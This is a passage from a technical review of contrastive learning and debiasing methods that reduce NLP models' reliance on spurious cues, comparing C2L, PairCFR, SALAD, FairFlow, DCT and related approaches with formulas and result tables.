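The transfer tests are less demanding than they seem. BERT's classification layer has one output for each entity in the training data, so a system trained on hotels, attractions and trains can't recommend a restaurant it has never encountered. Yang and colleagues state that they ignore such entities for all systems, so the systems can score only on entities that also occur in the training data, such as the areas "centre" and "north". The rise from 14.95 to 23.14 on restaurants shows that the divergence version chose better among these shared entities.

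It is unclear whether the ignored entities still count as missed when Yang and colleagues calculate recall. They attribute the low scores in the train domain to its large number of entities, which include 2,462 train numbers. But no system trained on the other three domains had an output for these numbers, so the numbers could lower the scores only if they counted as missed. In that case, even a system that always chose correctly among the available entities would score well below 100.

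This limitation affects every system equally, so comparing them is still informative. But the scores are low. The combined version reached 14.43 on trains and 11.41 on SGD, which is far from usable in an unfamiliar domain.

### The cost on ordinary requests

On the original test set, the divergence version scored 5.24 points, or about 14 per cent, lower than the comparison model. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to deleting phrases that contained useful information.

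This can't be the only reason, because filtering alone deletes no phrases and still lost 5.39 points. Filtering makes the training data less like the test data, where "centre" is presumably still the most common answer, so a system trained on the remaining examples may predict it too rarely. The frequency version also shows the usual trade-off, losing the least on the original test set (4.54 points) and gaining the least elsewhere.

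Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users depart from the training data. Suppose that some requests resemble the set with paraphrased words and the rest resemble the original test set. If we treat Entity F1 as a simple average, the divergence version does better overall once more than about 23 per cent of requests resemble the paraphrased set. With inserted sentences, the threshold is about 41 per cent. If nlpaug's changes are harsher than real users' variations in wording, the gains will be smaller and the thresholds higher.

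### Replications

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments or directly followed up on them. Later research has applied related ideas to other problems. *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning*, for example, deals with misspelled messages and incomplete collections of facts. Such work cannot confirm the MultiWOZ scores, which come from only one pair of models, BERT and GPT-2, both small by current standards.

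Yang and colleagues have published their code, and training both models took them about a day on a single graphics card. At that rate, a replication with five runs of the version with random deletion would take less than a week.

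## What is gained by a negative that lacks the decisive words?

The pairs that Yang and colleagues use train BERT to ignore some words without training it to encode the decisive ones. "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" and its debiased version both mention the price, and most of the other texts in the batch are about something else. If the positive is the only candidate about a hotel, BERT can identify it by topic, so training does little to make it encode the price. A more useful negative would be the same request without "moderately priced", or with "expensive" in its place, because BERT could then distinguish the positive from the negative only by encoding the price.

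Researchers have tested this idea mainly on reviews and natural language inference. For each text, they create a positive with a harmless edit and a negative with a counterfactual edit that reverses the correct label or removes the words that determine it. They need labels to know which words are decisive, so they add the contrastive loss to fine-tuning instead of using it in an earlier stage. BERT then trains on both losses at once, so there is no later stage in which it could relearn a cue without the contrastive loss to counter it.

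### How C2L finds a decisive word

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, find the decisive words automatically. They first train an ordinary BERT classifier and measure how strongly its loss reacts to a small change in the vector for each word. This is the length of the loss gradient, gᵢ for the word at position i. The score of a word w is

S(w) = Σ (average of gᵢ over the occurrences of w in the text)

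where the sum runs over all training texts that contain w. Because it is a sum, a common word can outrank a rarer word to which the classifier is more sensitive.

A high score may only mean that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. In the sentence "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the score picked out "celebrity". Choi and colleagues therefore check the words of each text in order of score. For each word, they use a copy of BERT that was not trained on the reviews to generate four substitutes. They blend the word's vector with the vector for a hidden word, so that the substitutes reflect both the original word and its context. The classifier then labels the four new sentences. If it puts two in each class, the word counts as causal and the search stops. In the sentence about celebrities, this check selected "not".

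In "the movie was boring", BERT might replace "boring" with "dull", "slow", "fun" or "great", which would give two negative and two positive labels. Substitutes for "movie", such as "film" and "show", should all leave the label negative.

Choi and colleagues use several substitutes because the classifier makes mistakes. It might label "this movie is noisy" as positive, and if that were the only substitute, the mistake would decide whether the word was accepted. Suppose that each substitute for an irrelevant word has a 10 per cent chance of changing the predicted label by mistake, independently of the others. A test with one substitute would accept the word 10 per cent of the time. With four substitutes, exactly two would change the label about 5 per cent of the time.

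The strict rule also misses decisive words. If each substitute for "boring" has an even chance of changing the label, exactly two of the four will change it only 37.5 per cent of the time. If all four change it, the word fails the test even though it is plainly decisive. Also accepting three-to-one splits in either direction would raise the detection rate to 87.5 per cent, but the test would then accept the irrelevant word 34 per cent of the time.

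Using four substitutes helps less against systematic errors, because the labels still come from a classifier that may rely on spurious cues. If it has learned to associate directors' names with good or bad reviews, replacing "Spielberg" with four other names could easily produce two positive and two negative labels, and "Spielberg" would then be mistaken for a causal word.

### The margin loss for "the movie was boring"

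Once the search has selected "boring", Choi and colleagues hide it to make the negative, "the movie was ___". They hide one of the other words to make the positive, for example "the ___ was boring". The blank is the marker that BERT's developers used for hidden words. The contrastive loss is

ℓ = max(0, m + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

where x is the original text, x⁺ the positive, x⁻ the negative, d the distance between two representations and m a margin, set to 1. The total loss is the classification loss plus λℓ. Choi and colleagues set the weight λ between 0.1 and 1, depending on the dataset.

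Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.4 from the original and the negative at 0.9. The loss is 1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. Training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away with equal force until the loss reaches zero, as it does at distances of 0.2 and 1.2. An encoder that gave all three texts the same vector would have a loss of 1, so a single well-chosen negative is enough to penalize collapse.

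Both edited texts contain one blank, so the encoder can only separate them based on which word is missing. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the distances, so hiding "movie" can still move BERT's vector, as long as hiding "boring" moves it further by the required margin. Distances of 2 and 3, for example, would bring the loss to zero. The contrastive loss also does nothing to separate "boring" from "exciting", which appears in neither edited text. The classification loss has to do that.

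Natural language inference needs two adjustments. If BERT's input includes the premise "a soccer game with multiple males playing" when it fills the gap in "some men are ___ a sport", it will probably copy "playing". Choi and colleagues therefore use BERT to fill the gaps in each sentence separately, though the classifier still labels the complete pair. They also switch off the contrastive loss for neutral examples, because a pair that has lost its decisive word looks much like a neutral one.

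### What C2L achieved

Choi and colleagues trained on about 1,700 film reviews or SNLI pairs. They tested on the original test examples and on versions that people had minimally revised to change the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The three middle rows use the same contrastive loss but differ in how they choose which words to hide.

| Version | Reviews, original | Reviews, revised | Inference, original | Inference, revised |
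|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.6 | 89.3 | 77.4 | 52.7 |
| Highest gradient score, no check | 90.9 | 91.9 | 75.3 | 53.2 |
| Check with one substitute | 89.0 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 53.0 |
| Check with similar training sentences | 89.6 | 91.1 | 75.0 | 50.4 |
| C2L | 91.3 | 92.6 | 76.2 | 54.5 |

On revised reviews, C2L gained 3.3 points over BERT, and the error ranges (± 2.0 for BERT and ± 1.3 for C2L) only just touch. On revised inference pairs, it gained 1.8 points, and the ranges (± 2.3 and ± 2.1) overlap by more than half. Hiding the word with the highest gradient score, without any check, produced 2.6 of the 3.3 points on reviews. A negative that lacks the decisive words may therefore help even if the method of choosing those words is crude.

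Choi and colleagues tested C2L without multiple substitutes, and this version scored 50.4 on revised inference pairs. It looks for very similar sentences in the training data instead of generating them. Its low score may therefore reflect the change in source as well as the drop from four substitutes to one, because a set of 1,700 pairs contains few close matches. The version with one generated substitute is a better comparison; it scored 53.0, and its range overlaps with C2L's.

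C2L also helped when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Choi and colleagues trained on one of three datasets (IMDb film reviews, food reviews, or short film-review excerpts from SST-2) and tested on the other two. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than BERT's in all six combinations. In natural language inference, training on telephone conversations and testing on letters or face-to-face conversations gave gains of 1.2 and 0.8 points.

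These gains mostly did not carry over to a stronger model. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) reran C2L with RoBERTa-large, choosing the weight of the contrastive loss for each dataset. Accuracy on revised reviews rose from 92.28 to 93.03 per cent, but average accuracy over six sentiment test sets fell from 88.16 to 87.10. Accuracy also fell on revised inference pairs, from 69.90 to 68.49, and on sexist statements that people had rewritten to be inoffensive, from 49.23 to 37.69.

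### Negatives rewritten by people

When a person replaces "boring" with "exciting", the new sentence provides more information than one with the word blanked out, because it has its own label. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why simply adding such sentences to the training data can make a model depend too much on the edited words.

They consider a classifier with two features, one that the edit changes and one that it leaves alone. The original text has the values x_r and x_c and a positive label. The edited text has c_r and x_c and a negative label. The classifier computes the probability of a positive label as f(x) = σ(w_r x_r + w_c x_c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradients of the usual classification loss over the two texts are

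∂L/∂w_r = c_r f(c) − x_r (1 − f(x))

∂L/∂w_c = x_c [f(c) − (1 − f(x))]

If both weights start at zero, both probabilities are one half and the second gradient is zero, because raising w_c would help with one text exactly as much as it would hurt with the other. If x_r is 1 and c_r is −1, the first gradient is −1, so training raises w_r. The two texts stay balanced, so w_c stays at zero. A model that has learned only from replaced adjectives may therefore miss the "not" in "This movie is not that good".

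Qiu and colleagues add a contrastive loss like InfoNCE. The positives for each text are other texts in the batch with the same label, and the negatives are all texts with a different label, including its own rewritten copy. For an anchor i, the loss is the average over its positives p of

−log [exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ))]

where s is cosine similarity, τ the temperature and n runs over the negatives. The total is λ times this loss plus 1 − λ times the classification loss. The rewritten copy pushes the encoder to record the edited words. The other negatives differ from the anchor in the rest of the text too, so the encoder also has reason to use the context. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with batch size, then levelled off or fell slightly. They suggest that too many ordinary negatives drown out the rewritten ones.

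The table gives the BERT results. The two columns of averages cover four sentiment sets and five inference sets from outside the training data.

| Training | IMDb | Other sentiment sets | SNLI | Other inference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts, ordinary loss | 90.15 | 85.42 | 78.85 | 52.41 |
| Original and rewritten texts, ordinary loss | 88.16 | 86.34 | 73.49 | 52.69 |
| PairCFR | 89.63 | 87.66 | 75.38 | 55.59 |

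Each version had the same number of training examples. Training on the rewritten texts alone barely improved scores on the other inference sets and lowered the SNLI score by more than five points. Adding the contrastive loss reversed part of that drop and raised scores on the other sets by nearly three points.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. With the ordinary loss, putting each text in the same batch as its rewritten copies raised the average on other inference sets by 0.83 points. Adding the contrastive loss to randomly mixed batches raised it by 1.46. Together they raised it by 2.90, more than the sum of the two. This makes sense because a rewritten copy can act as a negative only if it is in the same batch as the original.

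On a test set built around negation, however, BERT scored 40.96 per cent after training on original texts, 35.43 with human-rewritten texts added and 39.21 with PairCFR. RoBERTa scored 52.47, 45.79 and 55.19. Adding the rewritten texts thus made both models worse on negation, the best-known cue in natural language inference, and PairCFR's contrastive loss fully reversed the drop only for RoBERTa.

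As in C2L, neutral examples were a problem, and leaving them out of the contrastive loss raised BERT's average on the other inference sets from 53.92 to 55.59. The T5 model also did better with more rewritten copies of each text, averaging 58.62 with one copy and 64.51 with four. With 20,000 original examples, it averaged 61.22. The four-copy version had only 8,300 examples, but that was still two and a half times as many as the one-copy version, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

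### Negatives rewritten by a language model

SALAD replaces the human editors with GPT-4o-mini, which changes a few words in a text to reverse its label. To decide which words matter, Bae and colleagues remove one part of speech at a time, such as all verbs, from the training data and measure how much accuracy a fine-tuned classifier loses. If it loses more than 0.1, they treat that part of speech as decisive and tell GPT-4o-mini which words belong to it. To make a positive, they replace random words from the remaining parts of speech with a marker for an unknown word, choosing new words in each pass through the data. They use C2L's margin loss and, like Qiu and colleagues, weight it by λ and the classification loss by 1 − λ.

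Whole parts of speech are a crude unit. If removing all adverbs cost less than 0.1, for example, the positives could hide "not".

With RoBERTa-large, SALAD raised accuracy from 92.28 to 95.90 per cent on revised reviews, from 69.90 to 80.91 on revised inference pairs, and from 49.23 to 88.47 on revised sexist statements. These test sets contain the same kind of edit as SALAD's training data. On two sets of difficult MultiNLI examples without such edits, the gains were only 0.79 and 0.96 points.

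The improvement was larger on other collections of sentiment data, but much of it did not require decisive negatives. Averaged over six sentiment test sets, plain RoBERTa scored 88.16 and SALAD 93.05. A much simpler method scored 91.49, achieving about two thirds of SALAD's gain without a contrastive loss or negatives. It adds copies of the training texts with random synonyms, insertions, deletions and swaps. In inference and sexism detection, however, these random edits lowered average accuracy.

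Another comparison supports Qiu and colleagues' argument about rewritten texts. When Bae and colleagues added GPT's rewritten texts to the training data without positives or a contrastive loss, accuracy on difficult MultiNLI examples was 68.78 per cent, about five points below plain RoBERTa. The complete method scored 74.49, and 73.84 with randomly edited positives instead of the ones described above, so little of the gain came from choosing which words to hide in the positives.

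### When a text has several decisive words

Removing "excellent" from "This movie is excellent and marvelous" still leaves a favourable review, so a method that measures a word's importance by the effect of removing it will undervalue both adjectives. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, measured this in Kindle book reviews. A positive word raised the probability of a favourable label by 0.547 on average when the rest of the review had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but by only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones.

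They instead rank words by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues used to classify spurious features. Let p₁ be the probability of a favourable label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, given the rest of the text. If adding the word never makes a text less favourable, Cheng and colleagues' formulas reduce to

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

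Suppose "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.95 when it is the only adjective, and from 0.9 to 0.98 when "marvelous" is also present. Adding "marvelous" then reduces the simple effect of "excellent" from 0.45 to 0.08 and its necessity from 0.47 to 0.08, but its sufficiency only from 0.9 to 0.8. The improvement over simple effects must therefore come mainly from sufficiency. For a positive word, Cheng and colleagues average necessity over favourable reviews and sufficiency over unfavourable ones.

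The formulas fail for words that can make a text either more or less favourable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "excellent" makes a text less favourable when it follows "not". The word "not" can also turn a favourable sentence unfavourable, or an unfavourable one favourable.

They treat the top-ranked words as causal and the rest of the candidates as spurious. Accuracy was highest when the top 20 per cent counted as causal. Removing the spurious words from a text gives the positive, and removing the causal words gives the negative. The printed contrastive loss is the similarity to the positive minus the similarity to the negative. Minimizing it would push the positive away and pull the negative closer, the opposite of what they describe, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

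Cheng and colleagues trained BERT on one of the three review collections that Choi and colleagues had used, then tested it on another. The method raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Methods that rank words by simple effects achieved most of that gain. The best of them fell 0.1 to 0.9 points short in each of the six pairings of training and test collections, and with RoBERTa one of them did better than the method in three of the six.

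### Training the model to be undecided

C2L pushes "the movie was ___" away from the original without specifying where it should go. *FairFlow* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) gives such inputs a target. If a text lacks the information needed for an answer, the model should give every label the same probability. In natural language inference, for example, a model given only the hypothesis should assign a probability of one third to each of the three labels. This target directly penalizes the hypothesis-only guessing that Gururangan and colleagues found, but not reliance on cues that need a word from each sentence.

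Cheng and Amiri don't look for decisive words. They damage the input, or the model's processing of it, in several ways and call the results biased views:

- They remove the premise or the hypothesis.
- They remove a random half of the words.
- They shuffle the words.
- They use only the first two of BERT's twelve layers.
- They set 90 per cent of the numbers in the representation to zero.

For each kind of damage, the loss sorts the examples in a batch into groups. The intact examples form one group per label, and all the damaged ones form another, together with a dummy example whose output is the same for every label. With zᵢ as the vector of label scores for example i, G(i) as the other members of its group and τ as the temperature, the loss is

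L_debias = −Σᵢ (1/|G(i)|) Σⱼ log [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ)]

where j runs over G(i) and k over all examples except i. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times L_debias.

Two details may weaken the pressure towards indecision. As printed, the formula multiplies raw scores. The product with a uniform vector depends only on the sum of the scores, so it is the same for 3, 0 and 0 as for 1, 1 and 1. The dummy example therefore has its intended effect only if the vectors are first scaled to equal length, which is common with this kind of loss. Each kind of damaged input also passes through its own small network after the encoder. That network could learn to give the same output for every input, which would satisfy this part of the loss without changing the encoder.

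The method nevertheless improved the results. With BERT trained on MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 55.8 to 63.6 per cent on stress tests designed to expose shortcuts, and from 60.7 to 68.4 on HANS, a test set that misleads models relying on word overlap. Accuracy on the ordinary test set did not fall, at 84.9 against 84.4. The gains were smaller with RoBERTa, at 1.9 points on the stress tests and 4.0 on HANS. Cheng and Amiri also tested paraphrase detection and the extraction of links between genes and symptoms. Across all three tasks and three models, stress-test scores rose by an average of 4.6 points.

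Each kind of damage helped by itself. Removing the hypothesis raised the HANS score from 56.2 to 66.3, and setting most of the representation to zero raised it to 66.5. Zeroing values doesn't single out any phrase or cue, so the gain can't depend on showing the model which words are unreliable. However, the undamaged baseline scored 60.7 in one comparison and 56.2 in the other, so differences of a few points between kinds of damage mean little.

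Cheng and Amiri concede that one part of an input is sometimes enough for the correct answer, so indecision is not always the right response to a damaged text. If a review contains three words that each reveal the verdict, removing a random half of its words leaves at least one of the three about 88 per cent of the time. A model trained to be undecided in those cases would have to ignore sound evidence. This problem is less likely in FairFlow's test tasks, which all depend on relating two parts of an input.

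### Deletion, masking and rewriting

Methods that change selected words can delete, mask or rewrite them. The table shows what each does to "boring" in "the movie was boring".

| Edit | Edited text | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the movie was" | No sign of a missing word, and often broken grammar |
| Masking | "the movie was ___" | The position of the missing word, but no verdict |
| Rewriting | "the movie was exciting" | A normal sentence with the opposite verdict |

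The effect of deletion depends heavily on which word is deleted. Deleting "not" from "the movie was not boring" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, which is good as a negative example but harmful as a positive one. Masking "not" instead makes the sentiment unclear, so the text can serve as a negative without anyone assigning it a new label.

A drawback of masking is that it inserts markers that never occur in real inputs. C2L puts one in both the positive and the negative, so the encoder can't use it to tell them apart. In SALAD, only the positives contain markers, and the original text, like the negative, has none. The encoder therefore has to learn to ignore the markers, which takes up some of the training but doesn't create a new shortcut.

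Rewriting gives the model real sentences and additional labelled examples, but shows it only the changes that the editor thought of. It also takes more resources, because people have to write the new texts or a large language model has to generate them, whereas C2L needed about five extra hours of computing for SST-2.

None of these experiments compares the three edits on the same words with the same loss. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, SALAD's sentiment average is almost six points higher than that of their C2L rerun. But SALAD is also trained on the labels of the rewritten texts and benefits from the linguistic knowledge encoded in GPT-4o-mini, so the difference can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

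### When an edit has the wrong effect

A positive does harm if the edit removes a decisive word. C2L can make this error because its search stops at the first causal word. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", it might hide "excellent" for the negative and "marvelous" for the positive. Both edited texts are still favourable, yet the loss pulls the positive towards the original and pushes the negative away. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by removing all the words they consider causal from the negative, if the ranking has found them.

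A negative does harm if the edit fails to change the label, because the loss then separates texts with the same meaning. A failed mask affects only the contrastive loss, but a failed rewrite also enters the classification loss with a wrong label. Bae and colleagues show an example from CORE, an earlier system that uses GPT-3 and retrieved examples to rewrite texts. The original review calls a film long and boring. The rewrite should be favourable, but it contains "I hate this movie so much". When they added CORE's rewrites to the training data for inference, accuracy on the original test set fell from 87.50 to 64.65 per cent. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, though they did not measure how common these were.

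Even a successful rewrite can change too much. In the same review, a human editor kept "Long" and replaced "boring" with "fascinating". GPT also changed "Long" to "Short" and "ending credits" to "beginning credits". Such changes mostly add noise if they vary from text to text. But if GPT regularly changes "long" to "short" when it makes reviews positive, the model will learn to associate long films with negative reviews, a spurious cue that the original reviews may not have contained.

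## Can the pairs come from other training examples instead of edited text?

Researchers can avoid faulty edits by pairing texts already in the training data. The positive has the anchor's label but lacks the cue that usually accompanies that label, and the negative has the cue but a different label. Like counterfactual edits, this method requires labels and is used during fine-tuning. Here are four invented inference examples.

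| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A woman is singing on a stage. | The woman is not making a sound. | Contradiction |
| B | A boy is asleep in a car. | The boy is wide awake. | Contradiction |
| C | A dog is lying still on a rug. | The dog is not running. | Entailment |
| D | A girl is riding a red bicycle. | The girl is riding a bicycle. | Entailment |

If A is the anchor, B is the positive and C is the negative. A and B have different topics and share only the relation between premise and hypothesis. A and C both contain "not", but their labels differ.

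Suppose the encoder's vectors have two components, relation and negation. The relation component is 1 for contradiction and −1 for entailment. The negation component is 1 if the hypothesis contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. An encoder that ignores either feature sets that component to zero. The next table gives the InfoNCE loss for anchor A with one positive, one negative and a temperature of 1. In the middle column, the pairs follow the cue, with another contradiction containing "not" as the positive and D as the negative.

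| What the encoder records | Pairs that follow the cue | B as positive, C as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Relation only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Relation and negation | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Negation only | 0.13 | 2.13 |

When the pairs follow the cue, an encoder that records only negation does as well as one that records the relation. With B and C, recording negation raises the loss, but the encoder must still read "not" to distinguish A, which is a contradiction, from C, which is not.

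### Finding the cue with a weak model

Choosing such pairs requires knowing which examples contain a cue. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a small model to find them, expecting a model that small to learn mainly the simple cues. A model used this way is called a bias-only model. Theirs was a version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the standard version, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. It labelled 67 per cent of the development examples correctly, against 84 per cent for standard BERT.

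To check, they examined 1,000 training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 46 per cent it had predicted contradiction, nearly always for a hypothesis with a negation. In 51 per cent it had predicted entailment, mostly for pairs with at least five words in common. The small model had learned two well-known cues, negation and word overlap, without anyone specifying them. In one example of the negation cue, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the small model predicted contradiction.

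Sanh and colleagues then trained standard BERT with a method called product of experts. During training, they add the small model's score for each label to the main model's score and calculate the loss from the sum. At test time, they use the main model alone. With two labels, let w and m be the scores that the small and main models give to the correct one. The gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂m = −(1 − σ(w + m))

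where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If m is zero, the gradient has a size of 0.05 when the small model is confidently right (w = 3), 0.5 when it is undecided (w = 0) and 0.95 when it is confidently wrong (w = −3). The main model therefore learns most from the small model's mistakes.

### How DCT chooses its pairs

Lyu, Li and colleagues, in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, use these mistakes to build contrastive pairs. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning or DCT, works as follows:

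1. Train a small bias-only model on the whole training set and save a copy after each pass through the data.
2. Collect the examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6.
3. For each anchor, take as positives the 150 examples in this collection that have the same label and are least similar to the anchor.
4. As a negative, take the example with a different label that is closest to the anchor in the bias-only model's representation. Repeat this search in every pass with the corresponding saved copy, because the cues that a model's representations reveal change during training.
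5. Add further negatives from a queue of stored representations.

One of the mistakes that Sanh and colleagues list could serve as a positive for A. The premise is that New Kingston has few attractions for visitors, and the hypothesis is that it has many for tourists. The correct label is contradiction, but the small model predicted entailment because the sentences share so many words. This positive lacks the usual cue for contradiction and contains a cue for entailment. The sentence about Jon could be the negative.

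The queue holds vectors from earlier batches, so each anchor can be compared with many more texts than fit in one batch. Old vectors would become outdated as the encoder changes. To limit this, Lyu and colleagues compute them with a second encoder whose parameters θ′ slowly follow the parameters θ of the first:

θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

Here m is 0.999, so each step moves the second encoder a thousandth of the way towards the first. The published formula swaps the two weights, presumably by mistake, since that would make the second encoder almost a copy of the first.

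With R and R′ as the two encoders, the loss for anchor i is

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σⱼ log [exp(R(xᵢ)·R′(xⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(R(xᵢ)·R′(xₖ)/τ)]

where j runs over the set of positives P, k runs over the negatives and τ is 0.04. The total loss is 0.9 times the usual classification loss plus 0.1 times this one. If the vectors have unit length, a negative whose similarity to the anchor is 0.1 higher than another's receives 12 times the push. The closest negatives therefore dominate, which may be why a single well-chosen one is enough. Using 20 instead of one hardly changed accuracy on HANS, from 68.30 to 68.15 per cent, but leaving it out lowered accuracy to 65.79.

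### DCT's accuracy

Lyu and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, SNLI and FEVER. They tested it on each dataset's development examples and on sets where relying on cues lowers accuracy. For MultiNLI, they used HANS. For SNLI, they used Dasgupta and colleagues' scramble test, which contains sentences with reordered words. For FEVER, they used two versions of Schuster and colleagues' symmetric test, which recombines claims and evidence. The comparison methods include product of experts and confidence regularization, which trains the model to be less confident on examples that the bias-only model finds easy. All used the same bias-only model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

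| Test data | BERT | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.16 | 81.62 | 84.15 | 84.19 |
| HANS | 61.22 | 67.27 | 64.89 | 68.30 |
| SNLI | 90.61 | 83.69 | 90.56 | 90.64 |
| Scramble test | 72.74 | 79.51 | 83.21 | 86.40 |
| FEVER | 87.06 | 82.23 | 85.31 | 87.12 |
| Symmetric, version 1 | 56.53 | 62.19 | 59.69 | 63.27 |
| Symmetric, version 2 | 63.84 | 67.36 | 64.75 | 68.45 |

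DCT gained 4.6 to 13.7 points over BERT out-of-distribution and lost nothing in-distribution. Product of experts, which weakens the training signal from examples where the cue gives the right answer, gained almost as much on HANS and FEVER's symmetric sets but lost 2.5 to 6.9 points in-distribution. DCT keeps an ordinary classification loss on those examples.

DCT's lead over the other debiasing methods is less certain. On HANS it beat product of experts by one point, with error ranges of ± 0.85 and ± 1.21. Its settings are also the ones that scored best on HANS in each comparison Lyu and colleagues report. With a probability threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.6, DCT scored 67.13, slightly below product of experts.

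The HANS totals also don't show how a model improved. Half of the examples are entailments, which a model that relies on word overlap gets right. Sanh and colleagues report the two halves separately. Their standard BERT scored 98 per cent on the entailments and 27 on the rest, an average of 62. With product of experts alone, it scored 81 and 56, and with an added classification loss, it scored 95 and 41. These two models average 69 and 68, but the first made far more new mistakes on entailments. DCT's total of 68.30 could come from either pattern.

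Lyu and colleagues ran a control that Yang and colleagues lacked. They kept the contrastive loss but chose positives and negatives by label alone, and accuracy on HANS was 63.24%. So about 2 of the 7 points that DCT gained come from using a contrastive loss at all, and the other 5 come from how DCT selects examples. But Lyu and colleagues also add a second copy of the examples that the bias-only model gets wrong to the training data, to have enough positive pairs. If these copies also enter the classification loss, some of the 5 points may come from giving the counterexamples more weight, which doesn't require pairs.

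### What the probes found after DCT

Lyu and colleagues ran Mendelson and Belinkov's probes on the MultiNLI models. The probe sets contain equal numbers of examples with and without each cue, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

| Cue | BERT | Product of experts | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 85.4 | 86.7 | 80.3 |
| All hypothesis words occur in the premise | 88.8 | 92.4 | 85.4 |
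| Hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise | 90.9 | 94.1 | 89.0 |

After DCT, the probe's accuracy at detecting whether a hypothesis contained a negation word was 80.3%, down from 85.4% for the plain model. This drop removes only a seventh of the plain model's advantage over guessing, so DCT's better accuracy can't be due to the cue being erased from the encoder.

DCT does better on a second measure, which tests how easily a probe learns to recognize negation. The probe is trained on growing portions of the data, and its predictions are used to encode the remaining answers. The fewer bits this takes, the easier negation is to learn. With representations from BERT fine-tuned without DCT, the answers took 41 per cent of the bits they would take without a probe, and with DCT's they took 53 per cent. Mendelson and Belinkov found 64 per cent for BERT before fine-tuning, so by this measure DCT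 prevented about half of the usual increase in how accessible negation becomes during fine-tuning. DCT made negation harder to learn from a few examples, but a probe with enough training could still detect it.

### Using an ordinary model's predictions

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, select similar pairs using an ordinary model instead of a specially weakened one. They stop its training early or penalize large weights so that it doesn't memorize the labels, and they assume that its predictions largely follow the cue. An anchor's positives have the same label but a different prediction, and its negatives have a different label but the same prediction. For example, if the model labels every hypothesis with "not" a contradiction and every other one an entailment, A gets B as a positive and C as a negative. They then train a second model on a weighted sum of the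 contrastive and classification losses.

They divide the data into groups by label and cue, such as entailments with negation, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their one text dataset is CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is the mention of a demographic group. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the cue is the person's sex. Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

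| Method | CivilComments | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.6 / 92.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 69.3 / 91.1 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 68.9 / 81.7 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |
| Group DRO (needs group labels) | 69.8 / 89.0 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 |

Just Train Twice also starts with an ordinary model, but then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. Correct-N-Contrast was clearly better on the two image datasets. On the comment dataset, it did no better for the worst group, and its average accuracy was more than nine points lower. The only text result therefore gives no reason to prefer contrastive pairs to repeating the examples the first model got wrong.

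Choosing the right pairs was essential for images. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.5% to 62.3%, about the same as with ordinary training. The representations also contained much more information about the background.

They support the method with a theorem. For examples with label y, let D be the largest average distance between the representations of two groups. With probability 1 − δ,

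worst-group loss − average loss ≤ BC₁D + C₂ maxᵍ √(8 log(|G|/δ)/nᵍ)

where B limits the size of the classification layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change, C₂ is the highest possible loss, |G| is the number of groups with label y and nᵍ is the number of training examples in group g. If the groups have similar representations, the classification layer can't treat them very differently, so the first term is small.

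The second term depends on how rare the counterexamples are. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. With two groups per label and δ at 0.05, this term alone is 0.73 times the highest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees little, even though the method worked well. For the 1,521 MultiNLI entailments with negation, the term is 0.14 times that loss.

### When the cue is already known

If every training example has a label for the cue, no first model is needed. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On MultiNLI, with groups based on label and negation, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0 to 77.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.4. This gain required early stopping. Without it, worst-group accuracy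 was only 66.4 because the model fitted nearly all the training examples in every group, leaving little loss to reduce.

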